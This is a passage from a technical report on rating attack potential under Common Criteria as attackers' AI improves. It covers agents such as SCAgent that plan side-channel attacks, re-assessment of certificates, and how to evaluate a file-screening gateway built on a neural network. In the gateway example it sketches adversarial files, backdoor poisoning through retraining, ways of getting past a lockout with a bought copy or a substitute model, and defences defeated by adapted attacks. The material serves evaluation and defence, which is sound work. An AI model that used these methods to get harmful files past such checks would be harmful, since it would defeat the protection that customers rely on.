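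That makes attacks without a training device important. Ledger Donjon's *Non-Profiled Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks on ML-KEM* describes one that broke the reference implementation of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers, without training on a copy of the device. A reference implementation is a much easier target than a hardened card, but if the method worked on a certified product, the known-secrets row would score 0 and the developer's statement would no longer help.

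### How far the precedent carries to agents

ENISA's approach supports the convention suggested above for agents, which gives no points for the AI system's capability and scores only what the attacker still has to supply. Its row for known secrets also scores the material an AI system has to learn from, which the convention does not cover. The rule of dividing unattended time by three could also apply to an agent that works overnight, although it was written for slower processes, such as taking side-channel measurements and waiting for glue to harden.

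The precedent is weaker for expertise because a person planned every attack above. An evaluator could give 5 points for an expert without considering what the network had learned. An AI agent might itself choose the target value, find the leak and design the network.

The closest demonstration is on phones. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAgent, a system in which an agent explores apps for activities worth spying on. A language model then reads Apple's iOS documentation and proposes system readings that might reveal those activities, and a verifier rejects proposals that are invented, infeasible or uninformative. SCAgent found 39 previously unreported ways of taking such readings. It identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy, and with 95.0% accuracy when it did not use the channels known from earlier research.

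In a side-channel attack, the expert chooses targets and finds leaks, so SCAgent makes it plausible that an agent could plan such an attack on a chip. But Xu and colleagues exclude power consumption and electromagnetic emissions, which they say would need different measurements, noise models and checks. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) credits AgentSCA with the first use of a language-model agent in physical side-channel analysis. According to the survey, the agent reads a hardware description, writes measurement scripts and improves them using the test results. The survey doesn't report a success rate or the number of traces, which an evaluator would need before reducing any points.

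If an agent replaced the expert in the USIM attack, leaving a proficient person to connect the card and run the equipment, identification would lose 3 points and the total would fall from 13 to 10. Losing 3 points can lower a smartcard by at most one AVA_VAN level, because every band is wider than 3 points. The attack would still require the oscilloscope, the victim's card and a device with a known key. But an agent might be good at searching data sheets for a sibling product that nobody has identified. If it found one, a card rated High because no training device was available could lose that rating.

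## Testing and re-rating certified products as attackers' AI improves

An attack-potential score applies as of the date the evaluator assigned it. Its ratings for elapsed time and expertise depend on experts' knowledge and tools, which can change while the product stays the same. A European certificate can last five years, long enough for attackers' AI to improve.

### Why a score has a date

The car industry provides the clearest numbers. ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, includes an example of attack-potential scoring derived from ISO/IEC 18045. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce its points:

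| Factor | Levels and points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to one day: 0; one week: 1; one month: 4; six months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

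A total of 0–13 means high attack feasibility, the worst result for the carmaker. A total of 14–19 means medium feasibility, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The points match the generic Common Criteria table, but the time scale has no steps between one month and six months, so an attack that takes five weeks scores 17 for time here and 7 in the generic table. If the attack also needs an expert and specialised equipment, lengthening the work from four weeks to five raises the car total from 14 to 27 and moves the rating from medium to very low, skipping "low".

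Breier and Hou rated four attacks on car components that had no specific countermeasures, scoring each attack once for the first attacker and once for a later attacker who has the published procedure. The sums below are for time, expertise and equipment. Knowledge and window of opportunity score 0 because the attacker works from public information on a component they own.

| Attack | First attacker | Follower |
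| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading memory through an open debug port | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 (high) | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 (high) |
| Disturbing the supply voltage to get past an authorisation check | 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 (medium) | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 (high) |
| Power analysis of an unprotected cipher | 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 (medium) | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 (high) |
| Using an electromagnetic pulse to get past a boot or update check | 17 + 6 + 4 = 27 (very low) | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 (high) |

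The state of knowledge changes the last rating by 16 points. The follower still needs an expert and the same equipment, so the whole drop comes from time. The step between one month and six accounts for 13 of the 16 points. Breier and Hou chose the factor levels themselves, based on published attacks. Under the generic table, the drop would be the same if the first attacker had needed six months, but only 6 points, from 17 to 11, if the first attacker had needed two.

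Publication caused these drops, not AI, but AI could have a similar effect by doing the work that a later attacker would otherwise copy from a paper. For the electromagnetic attack, that work is searching for the right position and timing. An agent that cut the search from six months to one month would lower the car score from 27 to 14. Such a change is harder to notice than a publication because, although a model's release date is public, somebody has to try the model on that type of product before anyone knows which ratings are out of date.

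Breier and Hou propose rating an attack for a follower from the start, unless evidence shows the attacker would have to repeat the search on every unit. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, which gives a procedure time to spread. They also give no credit for a component's resistance until the required evidence exists. In their example, power analysis of a car's security module scores 27 with the supplier's evaluation summary and 8 without it. If somebody then publishes an attack on that family of modules, the summary is no longer enough and the carmaker needs test results it can review.

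Scores set this way should last longer, because most of the time that new knowledge or AI could save no longer counts toward them. But a strong component gets a poor rating until somebody pays for the tests. Also, a decision is reopened when the design or the assumed attackers change, when there is a new secret or security decision to protect, or when an attack is published, but not when attack tools improve.

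### What the EUCC already requires

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) contains the EUCC's rules on keeping certificates up to date. A certification body decides how long each certificate is valid, up to five years, or longer if the national authority approves. During that time the certificate holder, usually the developer, must watch for vulnerabilities.

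When the certificate holder learns of a possible vulnerability, it has to analyse the impact, including calculating the attack potential where applicable. If the attack is beyond the abilities of the attacker that the certificate assumes, the vulnerability is residual and the certificate remains valid. Otherwise the holder has to propose a remedy, and the certification body reviews the certificate. If no remedy exists, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

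Information about a vulnerability triggers this duty, so the duty may not apply when AI makes an old residual vulnerability easier to exploit. Holders must also monitor residual vulnerabilities in case a change in the "operational environment" makes them exploitable, but in Common Criteria that phrase normally means the setting where the product is used, not the attacker's tools.

The EUCC has a separate procedure, called re-assessment, for an unchanged product that faces new threats. The laboratory that did the original evaluation repeats the parts that the new threats may affect, mainly the vulnerability analysis, and reuses the results that still apply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) clarified that if the product passes, the certification body confirms the certificate or issues a new one with a later expiry date. If the product fails, the certification body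 withdraws the certificate and may issue one with a different scope.

The rules do not require re-assessment at set intervals. A certificate holder can request one, but risks losing the certificate. A certification body can also start a review for "justified reasons". National authorities must check at least 4% of certificates each year and can ask for a re-assessment of those they select. They select certificates according to risk, so they could concentrate on the products that AI makes easiest to attack. Random selection at the 4% minimum would give each certificate about an 18% chance of being checked in five years.

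### Re-rating known attacks

The easiest response to improvements in attackers' AI is to recalculate the scores of the residual vulnerabilities in the evaluation report. The report lists the points for each factor, so this is quick once the scheme has a convention for scoring AI help. The European Commission requires laboratories to keep their records, and certificate holders to keep a specimen of the product, for at least five years after a certificate is withdrawn. A laboratory that doubts a new score can therefore try the attack again.

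The list of residual vulnerabilities may leave out the attacks that matter most. Under the Swedish rules, evaluators list only those one step beyond the assumed attacker, so the report on an AVA_VAN.3 product would leave out an attack that scored 27. If the score later fell to 11, the product would no longer meet AVA_VAN.3, but rereading the report would not reveal the attack. Re-rating also can't reveal attacks the evaluators never thought of.

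### Estimating attack potential from CVSS scores

Certificate holders also have to deal with newly published flaws. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, counts about 40,700 in 2024. The paper proposes estimating attack potential from the CVSS data that usually accompany a flaw, but this is not an EUCC rule.

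The method uses the part of CVSS version 3.1 that describes how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each term has a few fixed values. Attack vector, for example, is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.2 for one that needs physical access. The result lies between 0.12 for the hardest flaws and 3.89 for the easiest. Malacario and colleagues assign 24 attack-potential points to the hardest and 0 to the easiest, then draw a straight line between them:

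attack potential ≈ 24.77 − 6.37 × exploitability

The estimate places the flaw in one of the bands from Basic to High. Malacario and colleagues checked the estimates against 20 vulnerabilities for which one evaluator had worked out both scores. The line gave the right band for 12, too low a band for four and too high a band for four. A regression line fitted to the same 20 also got 12 right, but it could never predict High.

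Overestimates are probably more serious than underestimates, because they make a flaw look harder to exploit than it is, so the holder may classify it as residual and not examine it further. Malacario and colleagues consider overestimates less serious, because at worst the evaluator checks a vulnerability that turns out to be residual. Four overestimates out of 20 would be too many for a tool used to decide which flaws people can ignore.

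The formula also does badly on some physical attacks. For an open debug port, exploitability is at most 0.91, which converts to almost 19 points and a Moderate rating. Breier and Hou give the same attack 3 or 4 points. CVSS treats physical access as a major obstacle, even though somebody who owns the device already has it.

The main problem for re-rating is that these CVSS values describe permanent characteristics of a flaw, so the estimate stays the same however much AI improves. CVSS separately measures the maturity of exploit code, which could change if somebody published an exploit written with AI, but the formula leaves this measure out. Malacario and colleagues suggest adjusting the estimate with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw. This would account for some of AI's effect, but a flaw can be easy to exploit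 and still attract no attackers. The conversion may help a holder decide which new flaws to examine first, but it can't replace an attack-potential rating.

### Raising the thresholds

A scheme could keep the points unchanged and require a higher total for each AVA_VAN level. Products would then have a margin against future AI, and laboratories wouldn't have to argue about how much AI helps with each attack.

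A higher threshold applies to every attack, but AI helps much more with some attacks than with others. If the minimum for AVA_VAN.3 in the generic table rose from 14 to 20, a card vulnerable to the 17-point laser attack described earlier would fail, even though the attacker still needs a laser workstation and somebody who can use it. A product whose easiest known attack scores 27 would pass, even if an AI agent could soon reduce that score to 11. If evaluators also lower attack scores to account for AI help, raising the threshold counts the same help twice.

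New thresholds also take a long time to arrive. The generic ones are part of an international methodology, and the European Commission allows laboratories to use its previous edition until the end of 2027. The smartcard thresholds are in a separate document that is easier to change. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* dates version 1.2 to April 2024 and version 2 to December 2025. ENISA published a draft of version 2 in February 2025, about ten months before that version became binding. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models catch up with closed ones in less time than that. Eurosmart, an industry association for digital security, has asked for a more agile way to update these documents.

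Even then, a new version applies only to certifications and re-assessments that start after it takes effect. The European Commission chose this rule because a change during an evaluation could disrupt the work and delay the certificate. A product certified under the old thresholds therefore keeps its level until its certificate expires or somebody starts a re-assessment.

### Shorter certificates and periodic reassessment

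Shorter certificate validity limits how old a rating can get, even if nobody notices that attacks have become easier. In Zorz's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026), Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, calls a certification document a snapshot of the product in the past. Her team found in 2024 that, excluding smartcards, about six in ten vulnerabilities matched to certified products became public after certification. Some of these were probably residual vulnerabilities, so the figure doesn't measure how many certificates were wrong.

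The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the length would double about five times even during a two-year certificate, and about 13 times during a five-year one.

Shorter certificates are expensive for long-lived products. Eurosmart (2022) points out that identity documents are usually valid for ten years, on top of the time needed to develop and issue them, so their makers must already renew certificates several times under a five-year limit. If a country issued one passport design for five years, the last passport would expire 15 years after the first was issued. Covering that period takes three five-year certificates or eight two-year ones. Passports also stay in circulation after a certificate expires.

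Shortening the maximum validity period for every product seems unnecessary. The European Commission already tells certification bodies to consider a product's characteristics when they decide how long its certificate is valid. They could issue a two-year certificate for software that an AI agent can copy and analyse, and a five-year certificate for a chip that attackers can study only with laboratory equipment.

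Periodic reassessment would keep the expiry date and repeat the vulnerability analysis at fixed intervals, perhaps every year. Unlike re-rating, it can find new attacks, and it costs less than a full evaluation because the laboratory reuses old results. But laboratories would need enough staff to re-examine every certified product, including many for which nothing had changed. The intervals would also be unrelated to AI progress, so a product could pass in January and be vulnerable to attacks that use a model released in February. Using the same laboratory, as the EUCC does, saves time, but that laboratory may overlook the same things again.

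It may be better to start a reassessment when attackers' abilities visibly change. A certification body could keep a few old products with known flaws and try each major public model on them. If a model found and exploited a flaw that had previously taken an expert months, the body would review certified products of the same type. The existing power to review certificates for justified reasons seems broad enough to allow this, but making it a duty would require new rules. According to its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the European Commission has also proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act, on which the EUCC rests.

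Certificates can also go out of date when AI finds weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Common Criteria leaves it to the schemes that use the standard to assess the mathematical strength of algorithms. In Europe, a separate list sets out the cryptographic functions that all national certification authorities accept, according to PQShield's *ENISA publishes draft of Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms version 3*. If AI broke an algorithm on the list, the authorities would have to change the list and review the products that use that algorithm.

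### Laboratories that use AI themselves

Testing a product without AI shows only how well it resists attackers who don't use AI. Under the European Commission's rules, laboratories that certify products at the "high" assurance level must be able to test resistance to state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources. If those attackers have capable AI agents, the laboratory needs comparable agents, or at least a reliable way to estimate what the attackers' agents would achieve.

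The laboratory may not need the same model as an attacker. ICCC's *AVA_VAN in Practice* (2026) describes how evaluators, from AVA_VAN.3 upwards, use the product's design, architecture and implementation as well as public information. An outside attacker would have to reconstruct much of the product information. A weaker model with the source code might therefore find the same flaws as a stronger one with only the compiled program. A laboratory could test this on old products with known flaws. It would still have to rate any attack it finds as if an outsider were carrying it out.

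The main obstacle could be access, if a developer offers the model only to selected organisations and the laboratory isn't one of them. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the AI Security Institute's successful runs were cheap.

Confidential designs are a more general obstacle. Laboratories must protect trade secrets, and a developer may not want its source code sent to an AI company's servers. Sending it there could also affect the product's score, because the points for knowledge of the TOE depend on how few people can see the information. A laboratory can run an open model on its own computers, but open models are some months behind the best. It could also use the open model on the confidential material and a stronger hosted model on the public version of the product, which is all most attackers would have.

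AI-assisted tests are difficult to reproduce because a model can give different results each time. One evaluation laboratory planned to present its successes and failures with AI tools, and its approach to reproducibility, at the 2026 conference, according to ICCC's *Real-World Applications of AI in Common Criteria (for Labs and Vendors)* (2026). A successful attack is easier to check because a second laboratory can run the finished exploit without knowing how the first one found it. A failure to find anything is much harder to check. If an agent finds a certain flaw in three runs out of ten, a laboratory that runs it once has a 70% chance of missing the flaw, and needs nine independent runs to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

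A laboratory that relies on AI to claim a product is secure should record the model version, instructions, tools, budget and number of runs so that a second laboratory can repeat the test. This record may not be enough for a hosted model, because the developer can change or withdraw the model before the second laboratory runs the test. An open model is easier to keep unchanged.

Evaluators may also lose skills if AI does most of their work, a risk on the agenda of the 2026 conference panel. They need those skills to recognise false findings and redirect a stuck agent. People working without AI can also find flaws that AI users miss, as they did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. A laboratory could have one evaluator examine each product without AI before seeing the agent's results, which would keep skills in use and might find flaws the agent missed.

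## Defining the target and a successful attack when the product contains a model

Before scoring an attack on a model, an evaluator has to decide where the target of evaluation (TOE) ends and what counts as a successful attack. Either decision can change the verdict.

In this hypothetical example, the product is a gateway that checks the files suppliers upload to a customer's purchasing system. A filter first looks for signs of tampering. A neural network then labels each file harmful or harmless, and the gateway passes on only those labeled harmless. The attacker wants to get a harmful file through.

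### Where the target ends

The developer has a nearly free choice of where to draw the boundary of the target of evaluation (TOE). Common Criteria (2022) lets a TOE combine several products, and the main restriction is that nobody may present the evaluation of a part as the evaluation of the whole. Everything outside the boundary belongs to the operational environment. The Security Target states what the developer assumes about that environment, and the evaluator doesn't check whether customers meet those assumptions.

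| TOE | Attacks that count |
| --- | --- |
| The model alone | files altered so that the model labels them harmless |
| The model and its filter | altered files that get past both |
| The whole gateway | also any other way to get a harmful file through, such as stealing an administrator's password or replacing the stored model |
| The gateway and its training pipeline | also planting samples in the training data |

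A larger TOE can be attacked in more ways, but it also includes more protection. Suppose the model mislabels 20% of altered files and the filter misses 10% of them. If the two fail independently, 2% of altered files get past both. A developer who submits the model alone has to justify the 20% figure. The easiest way to get a certificate may be to submit the model alone but list the filter as an assumption about the environment, because the evaluator then assumes the filter works. A customer whose filter is worse than the one assumed gets less protection than the certificate suggests.

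Training normally happens before delivery, so it counts as development. Evaluators inspect the developer's premises and procedures (one of the methodology's examples is checking whether the fence is high enough), but they don't score the attack potential of a break-in there. That seems reasonable for most attacks on the training process itself. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) point out that such attacks assume someone with full access to the developer's systems, in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, a review from Germany's BSI.

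Data from outside needs different treatment. If the gateway's maker retrains the model on files from customers, an attacker can submit files that plant a backdoor, so that the model labels any file carrying a certain mark as harmless. Accuracy on ordinary files stays the same, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. For conventional software, Common Criteria suggests exercising every external interface, noting which modules never run, and reading their code. That doesn't help with a neural network, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading the network's parameters. The evaluator should therefore rate the attack from the planted sample onwards, even if the retraining happens at the maker's premises.

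The boundary also determines how to test. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers tests of the machine learning component and leaves its integration with other components to separate tests. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and session history. In the example, ETSI's methods would measure the 20% and the Singapore institute's approach would measure the 2%.

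### What counts as a success

A conventional flaw usually either lets the attacker in or doesn't, but an attack on a model succeeds at some rate. That rate means little until the evaluator defines success. An attack on the model alone succeeds when the model gives a wrong label, while an attack on the gateway that contains it is harder because a harmful file has to get through and still work after the attacker's alterations.

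The definition of a successful attack also needs to specify which errors count. Berghoff and colleagues distinguish attacks that force a particular error from attacks that succeed with any error. Making the gateway block harmless files is also an attack, on availability, but a test that counted every wrong label would not distinguish it from the attack the attacker intends here.

Much research on adversarial examples allows only changes too small for a person to notice. Berghoff and colleagues report doubts about whether this restriction is necessary, because in many applications nobody looks at the data. Nobody reads the bytes of an uploaded file, so the gateway's evaluator should allow any change that leaves the harmful file working.

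The Security Target then needs a tolerated rate of successful attacks. If it states only that the gateway blocks harmful files, one success in a million makes that statement false, and probably no model could meet it. In 2020 Berghoff and colleagues thought that evaluations of AI might never offer more than probabilistic guarantees. They compared approval to a driving test, which enforces a standard even though some people who pass will still break the rules. A developer who sets the tolerated rate alone has an interest in making it generous, so it would be better to set it in a protection profile shared by the whole market.

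### A 2% attack with and without a lockout

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works 2% of the time, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 149 | 95% |
| 228 | 99% |

With unlimited tries, the attack is practically certain to work. The attacker needs 50 tries on average, which takes less than an hour at one a minute. If a proficient person can write the file-altering script within a week, the attack scores 1 for time and 3 for expertise in the generic table, and the gateway fails at every AVA_VAN level. A success rate of 20% per try would give the same score. The PIN attack was rated in the same way, by converting a low chance per guess into elapsed time.

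Now suppose the gateway locks a supplier's account after three rejected files. The chance of success is 5.9% per account, so an attacker needs about 17 accounts on average. If the evaluator counts accounts like samples of a product, 17 of them make the window of opportunity "moderate", which adds 4 points and brings the total to 8. The gateway still fails at every level. How much the lockout helps depends on how hard it is to get another account. If each registration takes a day and the attacker can't overlap them, elapsed time rises from 1 to 4 points and the total to 11, which is enough to pass at AVA_VAN.2.

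An attacker who can get just one account is harder to score. Rating the window as "none" would be wrong, because about one such attacker in 17 (5.9%) succeeds. Three random guesses at a four-digit PIN succeed 0.03% of the time, nearly 200 times less often. The points can't reflect this difference, so the evaluator has to compare the 5.9% with the tolerated rate in the Security Target and score the attack only if its success rate is higher.

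All these figures hold only if the tries are independent, which an evaluator shouldn't assume. Many models always give the same answer to the same input, so an attacker gains nothing by resending a rejected file and has to alter it before each new try. The 2% may also be a share of something other than tries, such as the customers who run a vulnerable configuration. The attack then always works against those customers and never against anyone else, so no number of tries against one customer raises the chance of success above 2%. A laboratory that reports an attack success rate should say what it varied between tries.

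An attacker can avoid the lockout by buying a gateway, trying files on it until one gets through, and then uploading that file to the victim once. If both gateways run the same model and it always gives the same answer for the same file, that upload is almost sure to work. In the smartcard table's terms, the 50 tries count as identification and the single upload as exploitation. An attacker who can't get a copy may be able to train a substitute model on similar data. Berghoff and colleagues note that inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original, even when the two models are different types.

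### Why the tester has to adapt to the defence

The 2% success rate applies to an attacker who ignores the filter. An attacker who knows how the filter works can build files that get past it, and each of those files then succeeds at the model's own error rate of 20%. The chance of at least one success in three tries is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, for this attacker, compared with 5.9% for one who ignores the filter.

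Suppose the Security Target tolerates 10% per account, and an attacker can get only one account. The attack that ignores the filter stays within that limit, but the adapted attack far exceeds it. If an expert using public information needs a month for the adapted attack, it scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise and 1 for an "easy" window. The total is 11, so the gateway can meet AVA_VAN.2 at most. A laboratory that tried only the first attack would have found nothing above the limit and could have passed the gateway at AVA_VAN.5.

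Many published defences have failed against attacks adapted to them. In their 2020 review, Berghoff and colleagues found no general defence against adversarial examples that reliably withstood adaptive attackers. Defences could work while their design stayed secret, but failed once attackers learned it. Some newer defences may be more robust, but only an adapted attack can show that. One common defence, adversarial training, adds examples made with standard attacks to the training data, so testing the model with the same attacks gives only weak evidence that it resists others.

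An attack can also fail because the tester made a mistake. Berghoff and colleagues warn that researchers have often made mistakes when applying white-box attacks, and that extra tests are needed to check that the attack works. An evaluator could first run the attack on the same model with the defence switched off.

Redundant models raise a similar problem. If three models vote and an altered file independently fools each one 2% of the time, it fools a majority only 0.12% of the time. But a file that fools one model often fools the others, so the evaluator should measure how often the majority is fooled rather than calculate it from the separate rates.

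Berghoff and colleagues recommend assuming, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows which defence is in place. This conflicts somewhat with attack-potential scoring, because the generic table gives points for knowledge that the developer keeps secret. The evaluator can treat the design of the defence like the password appliance's protocol description, and also rate the attack for an attacker who works out the defence from the gateway's responses.

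### Cheaper routes that bypass the model

An attacker who wants a harmful file inside the customer's network may not need to fool the model. For example, the gateway might pass on password-protected archives unscanned because it can't open them. A layman can password-protect an archive in a minute, so this route scores 1 point, for the "easy" window, and the 11 points for fooling the model no longer matter.

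Berghoff and colleagues argued in 2020 that the cost of a successful attack is the best single measure of how realistic it is, and that a reasonable attacker would choose a cheaper route that doesn't involve attacking the AI system if one exists. They add that attacks on the model may become worthwhile once the defender blocks the cheaper route, so an evaluator shouldn't leave those attacks unrated just because an easier one exists today.

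The existing methodology already requires part of this. Its list of generic vulnerabilities includes bypassing, defined as any means of avoiding security enforcement. It also lists "generating unexpected input for a component", which describes an adversarial example fairly well. But the TOE boundary determines which attack routes count. If the TOE is only the model and its filter, archive handling is outside it, and the gateway's maker can hold an AVA_VAN.2 certificate for a component that anyone can bypass. The maker can instead submit the whole gateway and instruct customers to block protected archives. Common Criteria allows such configuration restrictions, and the evaluator then tests the gateway with those archives blocked.

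*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act*, a talk at the 2026 Common Criteria conference (ICCC), goes further in this direction. It describes a modular protection profile for systems based on machine learning. Its approach relies on vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, aimed at AI-specific assets defined in the draft European standard prEN 18282, rather than concentrating on exploiting the model. This would probably catch the archive problem and the theft or replacement of a model. It would be a poor substitute for attacking the model, because an attacker can submit an altered file through the normal upload page without exploiting any conventional flaw.

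### Whether models fit the existing test requirements

Some evaluators doubt that a model can go through the rest of a Common Criteria evaluation. ICCC's *Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (2026), the abstract of another talk at the conference, describes the standard as rooted in determinism, meaning that a given input produces a predictable and repeatable output. Large language models don't behave like that, which according to the abstract makes traditional methods difficult, if not impossible, to apply under the requirements for design evidence (ADV) and testing (ATE). The presenters suggested keeping the language model out of the product's security functions for now and, in the long term, adding packages of requirements for probabilistic outputs to protection profiles.

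The wording of the test requirements partly supports this view. The developer has to supply test plans, expected results and actual results, the tests have to be reproducible, and the actual results have to be consistent with the expected ones. But the methodology also allows the developer to process raw results before comparing them, if the process is documented. An expected result could therefore be a count, such as at most 20 successes in 1,000 altered files. The methodology also uses a random number generator as an example of a security function, so random output alone can't prevent a product from meeting the requirements.

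Counting successes takes more care than recording a yes or no, because the count varies between tests. If the true success rate is exactly 2%, repeated tests of 1,000 files will mostly give between 11 and 29 successes, and the product will pass a limit of 20 only a little more than half the time. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same product. The test plan should fix the number of tries and the required confidence as well as the rate. An evaluator needs 149 tries without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

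Other difficulties remain even if a model always gives the same output for the same input. One is what ETSI calls the test oracle problem. Nobody knows all the correct answers in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a test has passed. The design evidence may be a worse problem, because a developer can describe how a model was trained and how its layers connect, but can't explain how millions of parameters produce a particular label. If the model keeps learning after delivery, the evaluator's results apply only to the version tested. Berghoff and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation at regular checkpoints, which they admit could be expensive.

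### What ISO/IEC 26160 and the two study projects are to settle

The committee that maintains the Common Criteria standards has split these questions among several projects. None of the projects had finished a standard by the committee's March 2026 meeting.

ISO/IEC 26160 is the one most relevant to testing. According to ISO, it will explain how the existing assurance requirements, and the evaluator's individual steps, apply to AI. It will also consider a new class of security functional requirements for AI, which would be a natural place to define a tolerated success rate. The project began in February 2026, and ISO lists it as newly registered, with a draft prepared by a working group. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *2026-03 Nuremberg WG3 Recommendation* (2026) scheduled the first working draft for 12 June and experts' comments for 31 July.

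Study project 25543 is collecting cases, including cloud services and AI, that don't fit the idea of a TOE as an IT product on the customer's premises. It may propose a new definition of the TOE or broaden the definition of "IT product". In March 2026 the committee extended the study by six months and called for contributions a third time. The fifth edition of ISO/IEC 15408-1 (ISO, 2026) came out in May while the study was still open, so a new definition will probably have to wait for a later edition.

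Study project 25240 has a broader remit. Since April 2024 it has examined how the two standards could cover AI-specific threats, security objectives and evaluation methods. The committee describes it as an incubator, and both ISO/IEC 26160 and ISO/IEC 25959, the planned attack-potential table for image recognition, grew out of it. In March 2026 the committee decided to continue the project.

National methods may be ready sooner. In 2025, ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, set up a group with French laboratories to develop methods for evaluating products that contain a model. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the results as generic approaches based on Common Criteria with some extensions, for which the group wants international approval. A shared protection profile looks further off. Many profiles are written by the technical communities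 of the users' forum, CCUF. None of the nine communities it listed in March 2026 was for AI, though the forum planned to discuss AI as a possible subject for a new community (CCUF, 2026).

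## Adapting the five factors to attacks on image-recognition models

ISO/IEC 25959 is a draft standard that adapts attack-potential scoring to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. It will contain a table of points for attacks on image recognition in uses such as face recognition, autonomous driving and video surveillance, and ISO/IEC say evaluators may also use it in other fields. The drafts circulate only among the committee's experts. The public proposal that started the project describes how the five factors should change but doesn't give any points.

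### Where the draft stands

Naruki Kai of Japan edits the standard. In March 2026 he had six co-editors from Japan, South Korea, China and the United States, according to the committee responsible, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3. The project entered ISO's work programme in September 2025. That month the committee asked for a first working draft by 21 November, according to its *WG 3 Recommendation Kunming September 2025 V10* (2025). Comments on a working draft closed in February 2026. The committee then called for more attack scenarios by 15 May, an updated draft by 12 June and comments on that draft by 31 July.

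All of this is still at the preparatory stage. The text must become a committee draft, then a draft international standard, and pass an approval vote, so evaluators can't expect to use the table soon.

Kai's abstract for an October 2026 conference talk, *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology (C31c)* (ICCC, 2026), reports that eight national standards bodies supported the project. The editors were still developing attack scenarios, and Kai also planned to discuss language models and AI agents, which are well beyond the official scope. He mentioned that later projects might try the scores on a model target of evaluation (TOE). Nobody has yet shown that two laboratories using the table would reach similar totals.

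One of ISO/IEC's two criticisms of the generic table in ISO/IEC 18045 is that it contains nothing specific to deep learning, so evaluators can't apply it to such products without changes or extra guidance. This is slightly overstated, because an evaluator can interpret the existing definitions broadly enough to cover a model, as in the gateway example. But two evaluators may interpret them differently.

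The other complaint is that the table has four levels of attacker, from Basic to High, while the EU's Cybersecurity Act has three levels of assurance (basic, substantial and high). This seems a weaker reason for a new table, because the EUCC already links the two scales. It uses AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 for "substantial" and the three higher AVA_VAN levels for "high", and it has no certificates at "basic".

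### Using scores to choose which papers to read

The practical motive is the amount of published research. An evaluator has to search public sources for possible weaknesses, and for deep learning these are mostly research papers. ISO/IEC counted papers from 2022 to 2024 on Google Scholar by the words in their titles:

| Words in the title | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| "adversarial attacks" | about 2,750 |
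| "poisoning attacks" | 613 |
| "deep learning privacy" | 568 |
| "buffer overflow" | 57 |

Spending ten minutes on each of the 2,750 papers would take more than 11 working weeks, and according to ISO/IEC, a low-assurance evaluation should be finished in a few months. The comparison with buffer overflows, a classic type of software flaw, exaggerates the difference, because new buffer overflows mostly appear in vulnerability databases rather than research papers, and evaluators have to search those databases too. Language models can now sort thousands of abstracts quickly, so reading time matters less than it did, but the laboratory still needs a rule for choosing which attacks to test.

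Under the ISO/IEC rule, evaluators estimate each attack's score and drop the attacks that need a stronger attacker than the evaluation assumes. Suppose a paper describes an attack that takes an expert two months and requires parameters known to only a few people at the developer. In the generic table it scores 24 (7 for time, 6 for expertise and 11 for knowledge of the system), so a laboratory working at AVA_VAN.2, which assumes a weaker attacker, can drop it.

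An attack can be scored from a paper only if the paper contains enough information. Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeded but seldom how many weeks it took them. ISO/IEC suggest that researchers could start publishing a value for each factor. This would help with new papers, but not with the thousands already published.

### Translating the factors

ISO/IEC want to redefine the five factors in terms that deep-learning researchers use, such as black-box and white-box attacks, GPU time, the number of queries to the model, and imperceptibility. They also distinguish digital attacks from physical ones. They don't assign each term to a factor, so the table below shows one plausible way to do it.

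| Factor | Deep-learning term | What the evaluator would have to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | GPU time, number of queries | how fast the attacker can compute and send queries |
| Expertise | experience with deep learning | whether the attacker can use existing code |
| Knowledge of the TOE | black-box or white-box | how closely the developer guards the model |
| Window of opportunity | number of queries, imperceptibility, digital or physical attack | whether anyone limits or notices the attack |
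| Equipment | GPUs, printers, projectors, lasers | how hard they are to obtain |

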